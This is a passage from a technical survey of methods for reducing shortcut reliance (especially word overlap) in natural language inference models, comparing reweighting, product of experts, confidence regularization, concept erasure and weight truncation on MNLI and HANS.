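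On HANS, however, the simplest method, reweighting, did best. Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five overlap features as the biased model. Multiplying each example's loss by one minus the probability that the biased model assigned to the correct label raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2%. The plain product reached 67.9%, learned mixing 64.0%, and learned mixing with the entropy term 66.2%. Clark and colleagues suspect that the more complex methods added to BERT's already large variation between runs.

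Weighting can fail where the product works. In another artificial dataset, the added token almost always ruled out one label but didn't indicate which of the other two was correct. The biased model then gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every example, so all the weights were about the same. Weighting scored 70.4% and the product scored 77.3%.

### Training both models together, and focal loss

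Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train the biased and main models at the same time, which saves a step. They prevent the biased model's loss from changing any layers the two models share, since it would otherwise teach the main model the shortcut. They also propose a second loss, debiased focal loss:

L = −(1 − p_b(correct label))^γ · log p_m(correct label)

With γ = 1, this is Clark and colleagues' weighting. With γ = 2, the usual setting, an example has a weight of 0.01 if the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and a weight of 0.90 if that probability is 0.05. Unlike the product, this loss never makes an example count for more than it would in ordinary training. It also doesn't depend on which wrong label the biased model rates most likely.

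These methods worked better than gradient reversal against cues in the hypothesis. With a hypothesis-only biased model, the product of experts raised the accuracy of Conneau and colleagues' encoder on SNLI-hard from 68.9% to 73.7%, while gradient reversal had lowered it to 66.3%. But accuracy on the full SNLI test set fell from 84.2% to 80.4% with the product of experts and to 73.5% with focal loss. BERT lost less than a point on the full set with either method, and its accuracy on SNLI-hard rose by 1.6 points with the product of experts and 2.5 points with focal loss. A stronger main model seems able to learn more once the shortcut no longer helps it, as in He and colleagues' comparison of BERT with decomposable attention.

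Two biased models can also train alongside the main one, with one using hypothesis cues and the other using word overlap. Training with this three-way product gave 68.0% accuracy on HANS and raised accuracy on MNLI's hard examples from 77.6% to 78.6%. Debiasing against only one shortcut helped mainly on the test for that shortcut.

### Making the model less confident instead

The product of experts loses accuracy on ordinary data because the main model learns little from examples that the biased model can solve. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found that most of the lost accuracy was on those examples. Adding the biased model back at test time restored accuracy on MNLI but lowered it again on HANS.

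Their alternative, confidence regularization, keeps every example at full weight and changes the target:

1. A "teacher", identical in design to the main model, trains on MNLI in the ordinary way.
2. A biased model gives each example's correct label a probability, β.
3. The teacher's probabilities are flattened according to β, and the main model trains to reproduce the result.

The flattened probability of label j is

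s_j = t_j^(1−β) / Σ_k t_k^(1−β)

where t_j is the teacher's probability. Suppose the teacher gives the three labels 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If β is 0.9, the targets become about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. If β is 0.05, the first target stays at about 0.89. The main model still learns which label is correct when the shortcut works, but it doesn't learn to be sure of it.

HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, and accuracy on matched MNLI stayed at 84.3%. The HANS gain was 14 points on the subsequence pairs, 9 on the constituent pairs and only 1 on the pairs that test the plain overlap rule. Training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities alone raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%, so part of the improvement did not come from the biased model.

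The method depends on having enough examples that the biased model can't solve. Utama and colleagues' overlap model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 for only 12% of MNLI examples, but for 53% of a dataset of Quora question pairs. Most targets in the Quora dataset were nearly flat, and accuracy on ordinary duplicate questions fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. The method is also less convenient than the others because, as *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) notes, the main model can't easily train at the same time as the teacher it depends on.

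The table compares the methods that use a biased model built for word overlap. Each pair of figures shows BERT's accuracy with ordinary training and with debiasing.

| Method | Source | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by 1 − p_b | Clark and colleagues | 84.2% → 83.5% | 62.4% → 69.2% |
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | 84.2% → 83.0% | 62.4% → 67.9% |
| Learned mixing | Clark and colleagues | 84.2% → 84.3% | 62.4% → 64.0% |
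| Learned mixing, entropy term | Clark and colleagues | 84.2% → 84.0% | 62.4% → 66.2% |
| Product of experts, trained together | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5% → 84.2% | 61.9% → 66.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5% → 84.0% | 61.9% → 69.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ chosen on HANS | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5% → 82.8% | 61.9% → 72.0% |
| Confidence regularization | Utama and colleagues | 84.3% → 84.3% | 61.1% → 69.1% |

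The ranking is uncertain. When Utama and colleagues ran the product of experts themselves, it did as well on HANS as their own method, scoring 69.2% with a standard deviation of 2.6 points over five runs. It lowered the score on the MNLI test set by 1.6 points.

Two rows also have an unfair advantage. HANS has no separate development set, so Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the entropy term by its score on the test, which they acknowledge as an important caveat. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues then did the same with γ to make the comparison fair, and gained almost three points. Even the untuned methods used knowledge of the test, because features such as "the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise" are the rules that HANS was built to catch.

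### Dropping the need to name the bias

An ordinary network with too little data or too few weights tends to learn the shortcuts first, so it can serve as the biased model without being designed by hand. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) demonstrated this with an artificial cue in 30% of MNLI's training examples. Early in training, BERT's accuracy was 100% on test examples where the cue was right and almost 0% where it was wrong.

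BERT's predictions at that early stage are not confident enough to be useful, since most have a probability of only about 0.4. Utama and colleagues therefore train a copy of BERT on only 2,000 MNLI examples for three passes, which makes it overconfident. They look for settings that give it 60% to 70% accuracy on the rest of the training data and a confidence above 0.9 on more than 90% of its predictions. Neither criterion uses HANS or any description of a shortcut.

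The short training run picks up the known shortcuts fairly reliably. In ten runs with different samples, the copies scored 79% to 85% on MNLI examples that a simple overlap model gets right and 56% to 59% on the others. The gap was similar for hypothesis cues. In one run the model failed to learn anything, but this is easy to notice and the run is easy to repeat.

With this copy as the biased model, the product of experts scored 68.5% on HANS, about the same as with hand-chosen features. But MNLI accuracy fell to 80.7%, a larger loss than in any row of the table above, probably because the copy also solves many examples by legitimate means. Utama and colleagues recovered part of the loss by gradually flattening the biased model's predictions during training, which raised MNLI accuracy to 81.9% but lowered HANS accuracy to 66.8%. In a similar experiment on paraphrases, flattening the predictions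 completely by the end of training brought the original bias back.

Sanh and colleagues use a smaller network instead of a smaller dataset. Their biased model is TinyBERT, a pretrained model with about 4 million weights, compared with 110 million in BERT-base. It trains on all of MNLI and reaches 67% accuracy. They read 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence and found that it had learned both the negation and word-overlap shortcuts without guidance. In 43% of the examples, it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the sentences shared at least five words.

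| Model | MNLI | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment | MNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 46.7% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 77.0% |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 76.5% |
| BERT, product plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 77.6% |

The last row shows the result of adding the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3. Averaged over the two halves of HANS, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.8% with the product alone and to 67.9% with the mixture. The mixture kept most of the gain and lowered MNLI accuracy by only about a third as much as the product alone.

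Models with similar average accuracy on HANS can again make very different errors. Sanh and colleagues list Clark and colleagues' product of experts at 65% on the entailments and 71% on the non-entailments, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' version at 96% and 33%. The first model rejects about a third of the valid inferences, while the second still accepts about two thirds of the invalid ones.

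### How weak should the biased model be?

Making the biased model stronger helps the main model up to a point, then makes it much worse. Sanh and colleagues tried biased models with between 4 and 41 million parameters. With the largest, the main model got 97% of the HANS non-entailments right but only 3% of the entailments, and its accuracy on MNLI was 28%, below chance. It had learned to treat word overlap as evidence against entailment instead of ignoring it.

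When the biased model is strong, it gets most examples right with high confidence, so those examples contribute almost no gradient to the main model. The main model learns almost entirely from the few examples that the biased model gets confidently wrong, some of which are probably ambiguous or mislabeled. The easiest way to fit these few examples is to predict the opposite of the biased model's answer.

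Most of the biased models that worked on MNLI had accuracies in the 60s. Utama and colleagues' briefly trained BERT reached about 61% to 65%, He and colleagues' hand-chosen features reached 65% and their bag-of-words model 66%, and TinyBERT reached 67%. This range is a useful rule of thumb for MNLI, but it may not apply to a dataset with stronger or weaker shortcuts.

Later work has varied the biased model further. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, derive it from the main model's lower layers, so no separate network is needed. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) combines the outputs of several biased models into one prediction, which it then uses in the usual product of experts.

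### Training again on the mistakes

A weak model can also just select examples for further training. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, a bag-of-words model forgot or never learned 63,390 MNLI examples, or 16% of the training data, over five passes. BERT then trains for a second round on these "forgettable" examples, with three passes and a lower learning rate.

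The usual cues are weaker or reversed in the forgettable examples. In MNLI as a whole, the average Jaccard similarity is 0.33 for entailments and 0.22 for other pairs, but in this subset it is 0.26 for entailments and 0.30 for other pairs. A contradiction word such as "not" occurs in 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of other pairs in MNLI, compared with 9.9% and 11.5% in the subset.

Average accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, with a gain of 8.4 points in the best of five runs. The improvement came from the choice of examples, since further training on 63,390 random ones raised accuracy only to 63.6%. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. The first stage of training matters too, since BERT trained on the forgettable examples alone got 68.2% on MNLI and 55.4% on HANS. The method also raised the HANS accuracy of a larger model, XLNet-large, from 76.1% to 83.1%.

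Some of this gain comes from a change in the best cutoff for predicting entailment. Before the second stage, BERT already gave HANS entailments somewhat higher entailment probabilities than non-entailments, but nearly all the probabilities were so high that only a very strict cutoff could separate the two. The second stage lowered the probabilities until a cutoff of 0.5 worked best. The benefit was also specific to overlap, with no improvement on the stress tests or MNLI-hard, although using a hypothesis-only model to choose the examples raised accuracy on MNLI-hard from 76.5% to 78.0%.

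*Just Train Twice* (2021) applies a similar idea to any dataset with unlabeled groups of examples on which a model does badly. A first model trains normally, but with extra regularization. A second model then trains on the full dataset, with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. As *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) explains, the method uses the first model's errors as a stand-in for those groups. In NLI, these could be non-entailments with high word overlap.

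Just Train Twice weights examples more crudely than 1 − p_b does, because it ignores how confident the first model was. Group labels may still be available for a small validation set, but using them to choose settings would again require knowing the shortcut. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) still includes Just Train Twice among the methods it compares on MNLI.

Rajaee and colleagues tested two of these approaches under the same conditions, running each three times and using TinyBERT as the biased model in the product of experts.

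| Model and training | MNLI | HANS, all | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.2% | 63.9% | 98.5% | 29.3% |
| BERT, forgettable examples | 82.7% | 73.8% | 91.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT, product of experts | 80.0% | 66.9% | 71.6% | 62.2% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.2% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 48.2% |
| RoBERTa, forgettable examples | 85.6% | 78.9% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 84.6% | 77.0% | 79.3% | 71.4% |

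The product of experts did best on the non-entailments, but it lost so much accuracy on entailments that its overall gain with BERT was only three points, about the size of the variation between runs. Training on forgettable examples gained ten points and lowered MNLI accuracy less, although neither method helped on pairs with low overlap. RoBERTa with ordinary training matched the HANS score that BERT reached after training on forgettable examples, and it was 4.5 points more accurate on MNLI.

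## Does erasing a feature from a model's representation remove the shortcut?

In the one direct test on NLI, erasure weakened the word-overlap shortcut but also made the model much less accurate elsewhere. Linear concept erasure removes a chosen feature, such as high word overlap, from a model's hidden vectors so that no linear classifier can recover it. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT, the model accepted fewer of the invalid inferences in HANS. But it also rejected more than a quarter of the valid ones, and its accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points. This is probably because the erased features are correlated with the labels, so removing them also removes information the model needs.

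### How linear erasure works

Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, trace the technique back to the failure of gradient reversal. An early version, iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020), works on the vectors of a model that has already been trained:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the direction that the classifier uses.
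3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none can predict the feature.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in a single step. It multiplies each vector x by a matrix P chosen so that the result has zero covariance with the feature z:

Cov(Px, z) = P Σ_xz = 0

Here Σ_xz is the covariance between the original vectors and the feature. For a yes/no feature, the condition means that examples with and without the feature have the same average vector. A linear classifier trained on such vectors can't achieve a lower loss than one that always predicts the feature's overall frequency.

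Many matrices meet this condition. LEACE uses the one that moves the vectors the least, measured by the average squared distance between x and Px. As Holsteg and colleagues give it, the solution is

P = W⁺UUᵀW, with W = (Σ_xx^½)⁺

where Σ_xx is the covariance matrix of the vectors and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse if there is one. Reading from right to left, W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. UUᵀ then removes the directions that still covary with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula assumes that the vectors average zero. If they don't, one subtracts the mean first and adds it back afterwards.

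Suppose a model represents four sentence pairs by two numbers each, and the feature to erase is high word overlap.

| Pair | High overlap | Vector | First number set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B | yes | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| C | no | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| D | no | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The average vector is (2, 0) with high overlap and (−2, 0) without it, so the two groups' averages differ only in the first number. Setting that number to zero would make the averages equal, which meets the condition. LEACE also makes them equal, but it replaces the first number with its best linear prediction from the second, which in these data is the second number itself. This moves every vector by 2, for an average squared distance of 4. Setting the first number to zero moves two vectors by 3 and two by 1, for an average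 squared distance of 5.

INLP would do more damage here. The best linear classifier for overlap subtracts the second number from the first, which gives 2 for A and B and −2 for C and D. Removing that direction leaves (2, 2), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (−2, −2). A new classifier can still partly predict overlap from these points, and a second round would leave only zeros.

However, even LEACE can remove information that the classifier needs. Suppose A, B and C are entailments and D isn't. A linear classifier can get all four right from the original vectors, for example by predicting entailment when the two numbers add up to more than −1. After erasure, B and D have the same vector, so no classifier can get both right.

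The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. If the high-overlap examples had the values −2 and 2 and the others had −1 and 1, both groups would average zero, but a nonlinear classifier could still tell them apart by absolute value.

The HEX projection uses algebra similar to LEACE's, but it acts on the scores in a training batch rather than on hidden vectors. It removes whatever a bag-of-words model can explain, whereas LEACE removes a specific feature that someone has labeled. LEACE's erasure also stays in place when the model makes predictions, while the HEX projection is used only during training.

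### Finding the features automatically

Erasure requires a list of features, which researchers had to write themselves until recently. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava published UNMASK, a system that compiles the list automatically and checks whether a given classifier uses each feature.

They first gave the language model GPT-4o 5,000 MNLI examples in small batches, without their labels. For each batch, GPT-4o proposed up to five superficial patterns and wrote each one as a line of Python code that is either true or false for a sentence pair. This produced 625 candidates. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against the examples and sent faulty lines back for rewriting. They then removed duplicates, including patterns that were true of mostly the same examples, which left 172.

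Ravuru and Srivastava next tested whether each pattern was statistically associated with a label. Their main measure was the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A pattern had to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test corrected for the number of patterns, then meet both criteria again on the 30% of examples held back for this purpose. They ranked the patterns that passed by a combination of strength, frequency and precision, and kept the top ten.

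An association in the data doesn't show that a model uses the pattern, so the researchers edited examples. GPT-4o rewrote a sentence pair to remove the pattern but keep the relation between the sentences. Qwen3-32B labeled the new pair without seeing the original label, and the researchers discarded the edit if the two labels differed. One contradiction pairs the premise that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form with the hypothesis that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may do so "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited hypothesis, they cannot use the form because the style is unknown. This still contradicts the premise, but without the words "neither" and "no one".

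A feature counted as one the model uses if the model's probability for the label associated with it fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
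| They share over half as many words as the shorter one has | entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | yes | yes |
| Their Jaccard similarity is above 0.4 | entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | yes | yes |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
| Only one sentence has "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" | contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | yes | yes |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | yes | yes |
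| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | yes | no |
| Both have a word like "all" or "never", but only one has a negative one | contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | no | no |

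In all three training runs, the test confirmed the same nine of the ten features on BERT and the same six on RoBERTa. The drops in the table appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the three features that only BERT uses. The system thus rediscovered word-overlap bias and contradiction-word bias without instructions to look for them.

The one feature that failed on both models is weaker evidence than it seems for Ravuru and Srivastava's suggestion that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The average fall was 7.4 points, larger than for two of the features that passed. The test had only 27 edited examples and, by their own estimate, about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

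The edits also can't isolate a single feature. GPT-4o removed several at once when they occurred together, as with the four in the Nepal example, so each fall is an upper limit on that feature's effect. The three overlap patterns are nearly the same feature measured at different thresholds. Rewriting an entailed hypothesis to share fewer words with its premise can also make the inference harder or change the label slightly. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that the original label clearly still applied to 45.

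The method does not always find a shortcut. On two sets of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 patterns made up of words such as "superb" and "awful", and removing them barely changed BERT's predictions. They argue that the task measures sentiment words, whereas word overlap has no logical connection to entailment.

### The side-by-side comparison

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed features to compare debiasing methods, training each model three times with different random seeds. Besides LEACE, they tested a product of experts whose biased model receives only the ten or fewer yes/no features. A reweighted version also gives more weight to rare combinations of feature and label, such as non-entailments with high overlap. "Balanced fine-tuning" trains the whole model further on a sample in which every such combination is equally common. They also tested Just Train Twice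 and SCER, which penalizes certain directions in the vectors.

The table shows accuracy on HANS, with the standard deviation over the three runs. The non-entailment figures are averages across the three HANS groups. Ravuru and Srivastava report the entailment figures only for LEACE, and the others are calculated from the overall scores.

| Method | BERT, all | BERT, non-entailment | BERT, entailment | RoBERTa, all | RoBERTa, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment |
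|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4% ± 1.7 | 5% | 99% | 74.5% ± 1.4 | 50% | 98% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% ± 4.1 | 33% | 95% | 78.0% ± 1.1 | 59% | 97% |
| Product of experts, reweighted | 65.0% ± 4.4 | 37% | 93% | 78.6% ± 0.6 | 62% | 95% |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 56.8% ± 3.5 | 16% | 97% | 76.7% ± 0.7 | 56% | 98% |
| SCER | 59.6% ± 2.9 | 21% | 98% | 75.3% ± 1.2 | 52% | 99% |
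| Just Train Twice | 58.2% ± 2.1 | 31% | 85% | 72.5% ± 0.3 | 51% | 94% |
| LEACE | 57.3% ± 4.2 | 40% | 72% | 71.6% ± 5.4 | 72% | 59% |

LEACE gave the highest accuracy on non-entailments with both models, but only because the models answered "entailment" less often in general. On BERT, accuracy on entailments fell from 99% to 72%, and the overall gain of 5 points is less than two standard errors. On RoBERTa, overall accuracy fell. The true loss may be larger than reported, because RoBERTa's accuracies on the two classes, 72% and 59%, average about 66%, not the reported 71.6%.

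The other methods also lower accuracy on ordinary data much less than LEACE does. BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI with ordinary training and 83.7% with the product of experts, but LEACE lowered its score by about 15 points. Neither BERT nor RoBERTa was trained on SNLI, where LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy from 80.1% to 62.6% and RoBERTa's only from 84.3% to 82.3%.

Erasing negation didn't remove contradiction-word bias in BERT either. Ravuru and Srivastava divided MNLI's development set into six groups by label and whether a negation was present. BERT's accuracy on its worst group was 62% with ordinary training, 73% with the reweighted product of experts, and 35% with LEACE. For RoBERTa, LEACE left worst-group accuracy unchanged at 71%, while the product of experts raised it to 77%.

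The product of experts clearly performs best on BERT, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Its accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments was 51%, 75% and 37% in the three runs. BERT's starting score of 52.4% is also low compared with the 61% to 64% in most debiasing studies, which leaves more room for improvement. The final score of 65% is near the bottom of the range that other researchers have reached with similar methods.

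The automatic search may account for little of the improvement. When Ravuru and Srivastava gave the biased model only the ten single words most strongly tied to a label, the product of experts still reached 60.5% on HANS, even though single words can't show whether two sentences overlap. They ran that comparison with one seed, so the remaining 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why erasure does badly here

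All HANS hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premises, so nearly every pair has the overlap features. Erasing those features should therefore subtract roughly the same thing from every vector, which lowers the entailment scores of valid and invalid inferences alike. This would explain why accuracy rose on the invalid half of HANS and fell on the valid half. Such a shift can also raise overall accuracy without improving the model's understanding, because BERT already gives valid HANS inferences slightly higher entailment scores than invalid ones, as the work on forgettable examples found.

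Erasure is a problem on ordinary data because the features are informative. In Ravuru and Srivastava's sample, which had equal numbers of each label, 56% of the pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.4 were entailments, compared with about 29% of the rest. If LEACE has erased this feature from the last layer, just before a linear classifier computes the scores, the average entailment score must be the same for both groups of pairs. Giving such different groups the same average score must introduce errors, as in Parikh, Petersen and colleagues' argument about fairness.

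Holsteg and colleagues measured how much useful information erasure removes. They trained BERT to tell whether a biography was a professor's, then erased the person's gender from BERT's vectors. They varied how often gender and profession went together in the training data. When 90% of the professors were men and 90% of the others were women, the erasure method LEACE left only 7% of the squared covariance between the vectors and the profession. A simpler method, SAL, left 0.1%.

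The same effect appears in Ravuru and Srivastava's film reviews. Erasing eight patterns made up of sentiment words lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%, even though the edits had indicated that BERT didn't depend on them. None of the other methods changed accuracy by more than half a point. Erasure did better on a dataset of toxic comments, where the main features were mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation. It raised BERT's accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 65.4%, though retraining the last layer on balanced groups reached 71.8%.

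The number of erased features probably matters too. Three labels differ along at most two directions in the vectors, and erasing a feature can remove part of them. BERT lost up to nine directions and RoBERTa up to six, which may be one reason RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI held up better. Erasure may also come too late, because BERT compares the words of the two sentences in its attention layers. By the last layer, the directions for word overlap and entailment may already be almost the same.

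### Keeping the task information

If erasure fails because it also removes the labels, one solution is to protect them explicitly. SPLINCE, the method Holsteg and colleagues propose, adds a second condition to LEACE's:

P Σ_xz = 0 and P Σ_xy = Σ_xy

where y is the task label. The first condition removes the feature, and the second leaves the covariance between the vectors and the label exactly as it was. Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that moves the vectors the least.

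In the four-pair example, with A, B and C as entailments, the covariance with the label points in the direction (3, 1). LEACE changes the direction to (1, 1) and reduces the squared length to a fifth. SPLINCE preserves the original covariance by mapping each vector (x₁, x₂) to (3x₂, x₂). A and D stay in place, but B moves from (1, −1) to (−3, −1), and the average squared distance the vectors move rises from 4 under LEACE to 8. B and D still end up at the same point, so SPLINCE doesn't recover the information needed to tell them apart.

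Holsteg and colleagues prove that, in general, if a linear classifier is retrained after erasure without regularization (a penalty on large weights), every method that removes the same directions leads to the same predictions. In the example, LEACE, SPLINCE and setting the first number to zero all leave vectors that depend only on x₂, and retraining can compensate for any difference in how the vectors encode x₂. SPLINCE can therefore help only if the classifier stays fixed or is retrained with regularization.

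It did help in some of those cases. SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE on the biographies, and on toxic comments where the feature was the language, when the feature and the label were strongly correlated. In another experiment, Holsteg and colleagues tried to remove stereotypes about professions from the language model Llama 2 7B but keep factual gender, as in "waitress". Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she". The factual score's effect on the odds of "he" fell from a factor of 15.7 to 12.1 with LEACE and rose to 24.3 with SPLINCE, so SPLINCE didn't preserve the model's behavior exactly either. On the full set of 28 professions, where gender and profession are less closely related, the two methods did about equally well.

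Nobody seems to have tried SPLINCE on NLI. It would be a natural next test because it could protect the two label directions while removing overlap. But the method requires the feature and label directions to be distinct, and it distorts the vectors more as those directions get closer together. That could be a serious problem with nine features that all predict a label.

### Removing non-linear traces as well

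A more thorough erasure would also stop non-linear classifiers from recovering the feature. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) proposes LEOPARD, which is designed to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for each value of the feature, whereas LEACE equalizes only the averages. LEOPARD learns an orthogonal projection by minimizing the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero only if they are identical. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. The best version applies LEACE first and then removes further dimensions.

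Saillenfest and Lemberger tested erasure on gender and race, not on NLI. In one experiment, they trained small neural networks to predict gender and profession from BERT encodings of biographies after erasure.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
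| random guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

With 150 dimensions, the networks can recover almost nothing about gender, but they also get many more professions wrong. Two earlier non-linear methods lowered profession accuracy further, to 51% and 56%. The networks predicted gender slightly better after those methods (56.4% and 58.8%), but both methods removed more information about gender than LEOPARD did when measured by the effort a classifier needs to predict it. Word overlap is much more closely tied to entailment than gender is to most professions, so erasing it would probably lower accuracy more on NLI.

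### Penalizing a direction during training

SCER, from Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, discourages the classifier from using a feature without requiring the vectors to lose it. It needs training examples marked for the feature. During training, it computes the average vector for each combination of label and feature, and from these it derives two directions:

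- The *spurious direction* is the average difference between examples with the same label but different values of the feature, such as contradictions with and without a negation.
- The *core direction* is the average difference between examples with different labels but the same value of the feature.

The training loss is

L = L_worst + λ_s · L_spur − λ_c · L_core

L_worst gives the most weight to the groups with the highest loss. L_spur and L_core grow as the classifier's weights align with the spurious and core directions, respectively. The comparison is between examples with the same label, so the feature can remain correlated with the label overall. This avoids one of the main problems with erasure.

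On MNLI, SCER raised worst-group accuracy from 66.8% to 76.8%, and average accuracy hardly changed (80.9% and 80.4%). But GroupDRO, an older method that only upweights the groups with the highest loss, reached 76.0%. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from L_worst, with less than a point from the two directions. The standard groups for this test are based on negation, the cue Ravuru and Srivastava also used when they ran SCER. In their comparison with BERT, SCER did slightly better than the product of experts on the worst negation group (74% against 71%) but worse on HANS. The weaker HANS result makes sense because SCER received no information about overlap, and it is more surprising that SCER still gained 7 points there.

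### Undoing part of the fine-tuning

The most recent proposal works on the model's weights and doesn't need to identify a feature at all. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, start from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix, ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base. Singular value decomposition writes this change as a sum of simple components, ordered from largest to smallest:

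ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

One method keeps only the largest components of the weight change from fine-tuning and adds them back to the base weights. The idea is that fine-tuning puts broadly useful patterns into the large components and weaker, less consistent patterns, including shortcuts, into the small ones.

Sun and Troitskii tested this in June 2026 on three instruction-tuned language models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 billion) and four datasets, including MNLI with word overlap as the shortcut. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples that follow the shortcut and examples that go against it. For all twelve combinations of model and dataset, they found a setting that narrowed the gap and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The gap shrank by between 23%, for Gemma on MNLI, and 68%, for the smaller Qwen model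 on toxic comments. They describe the best result as a fivefold reduction, but a 68% reduction is about threefold.

The best settings kept 5% to 20% of the components. That discards most of the change from fine-tuning, since it takes 73% to 78% of the components to account for 90% of its squared size. The models may therefore have partly reverted to their state before fine-tuning, and Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from selective removal of the shortcut.

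They do give an example of a pure return to the base model. They fine-tuned a model on film reviews in which a marker appeared in every negative review and no positive one. The model scored 51% on a test set where the marker was uninformative. Discarding components raised its accuracy steadily to 87%, almost the base model's 88%, as the gap shrank. On the four ordinary datasets, by contrast, accuracy stayed near the fine-tuned level while the gap narrowed. Keeping the smallest components or a random selection worked less well, so the order of the components seems to matter.

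Sun and Troitskii call the method label-free, but only the truncation works without labels. They chose how many components to keep by finding the number that reduced the gap most, and measuring the gap requires knowing which examples go against the shortcut. They report the result at that setting, which probably makes the reductions look somewhat larger than they would be on new data. They also didn't test the models on HANS, so it isn't known whether a smaller gap on MNLI would carry over to sentences like "The actor was paid by the judge".

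## Do debiased models really stop relying on word overlap?

The debiased models that researchers have examined closely still rely on word overlap. When every word of a hypothesis also occurs in the premise, they are less likely than ordinary models to accept an invalid hypothesis but more likely to reject a valid one. They do no better than ordinary models on entailments with few shared words. Word overlap is also usually easier to detect in their hidden vectors, though this alone doesn't show that they misuse it.

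### Accuracy at each level of overlap

Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on SNLI's training, development and test sets combined. They sorted the pairs into seven groups by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise.

| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
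| 0.8 to 1.0 | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
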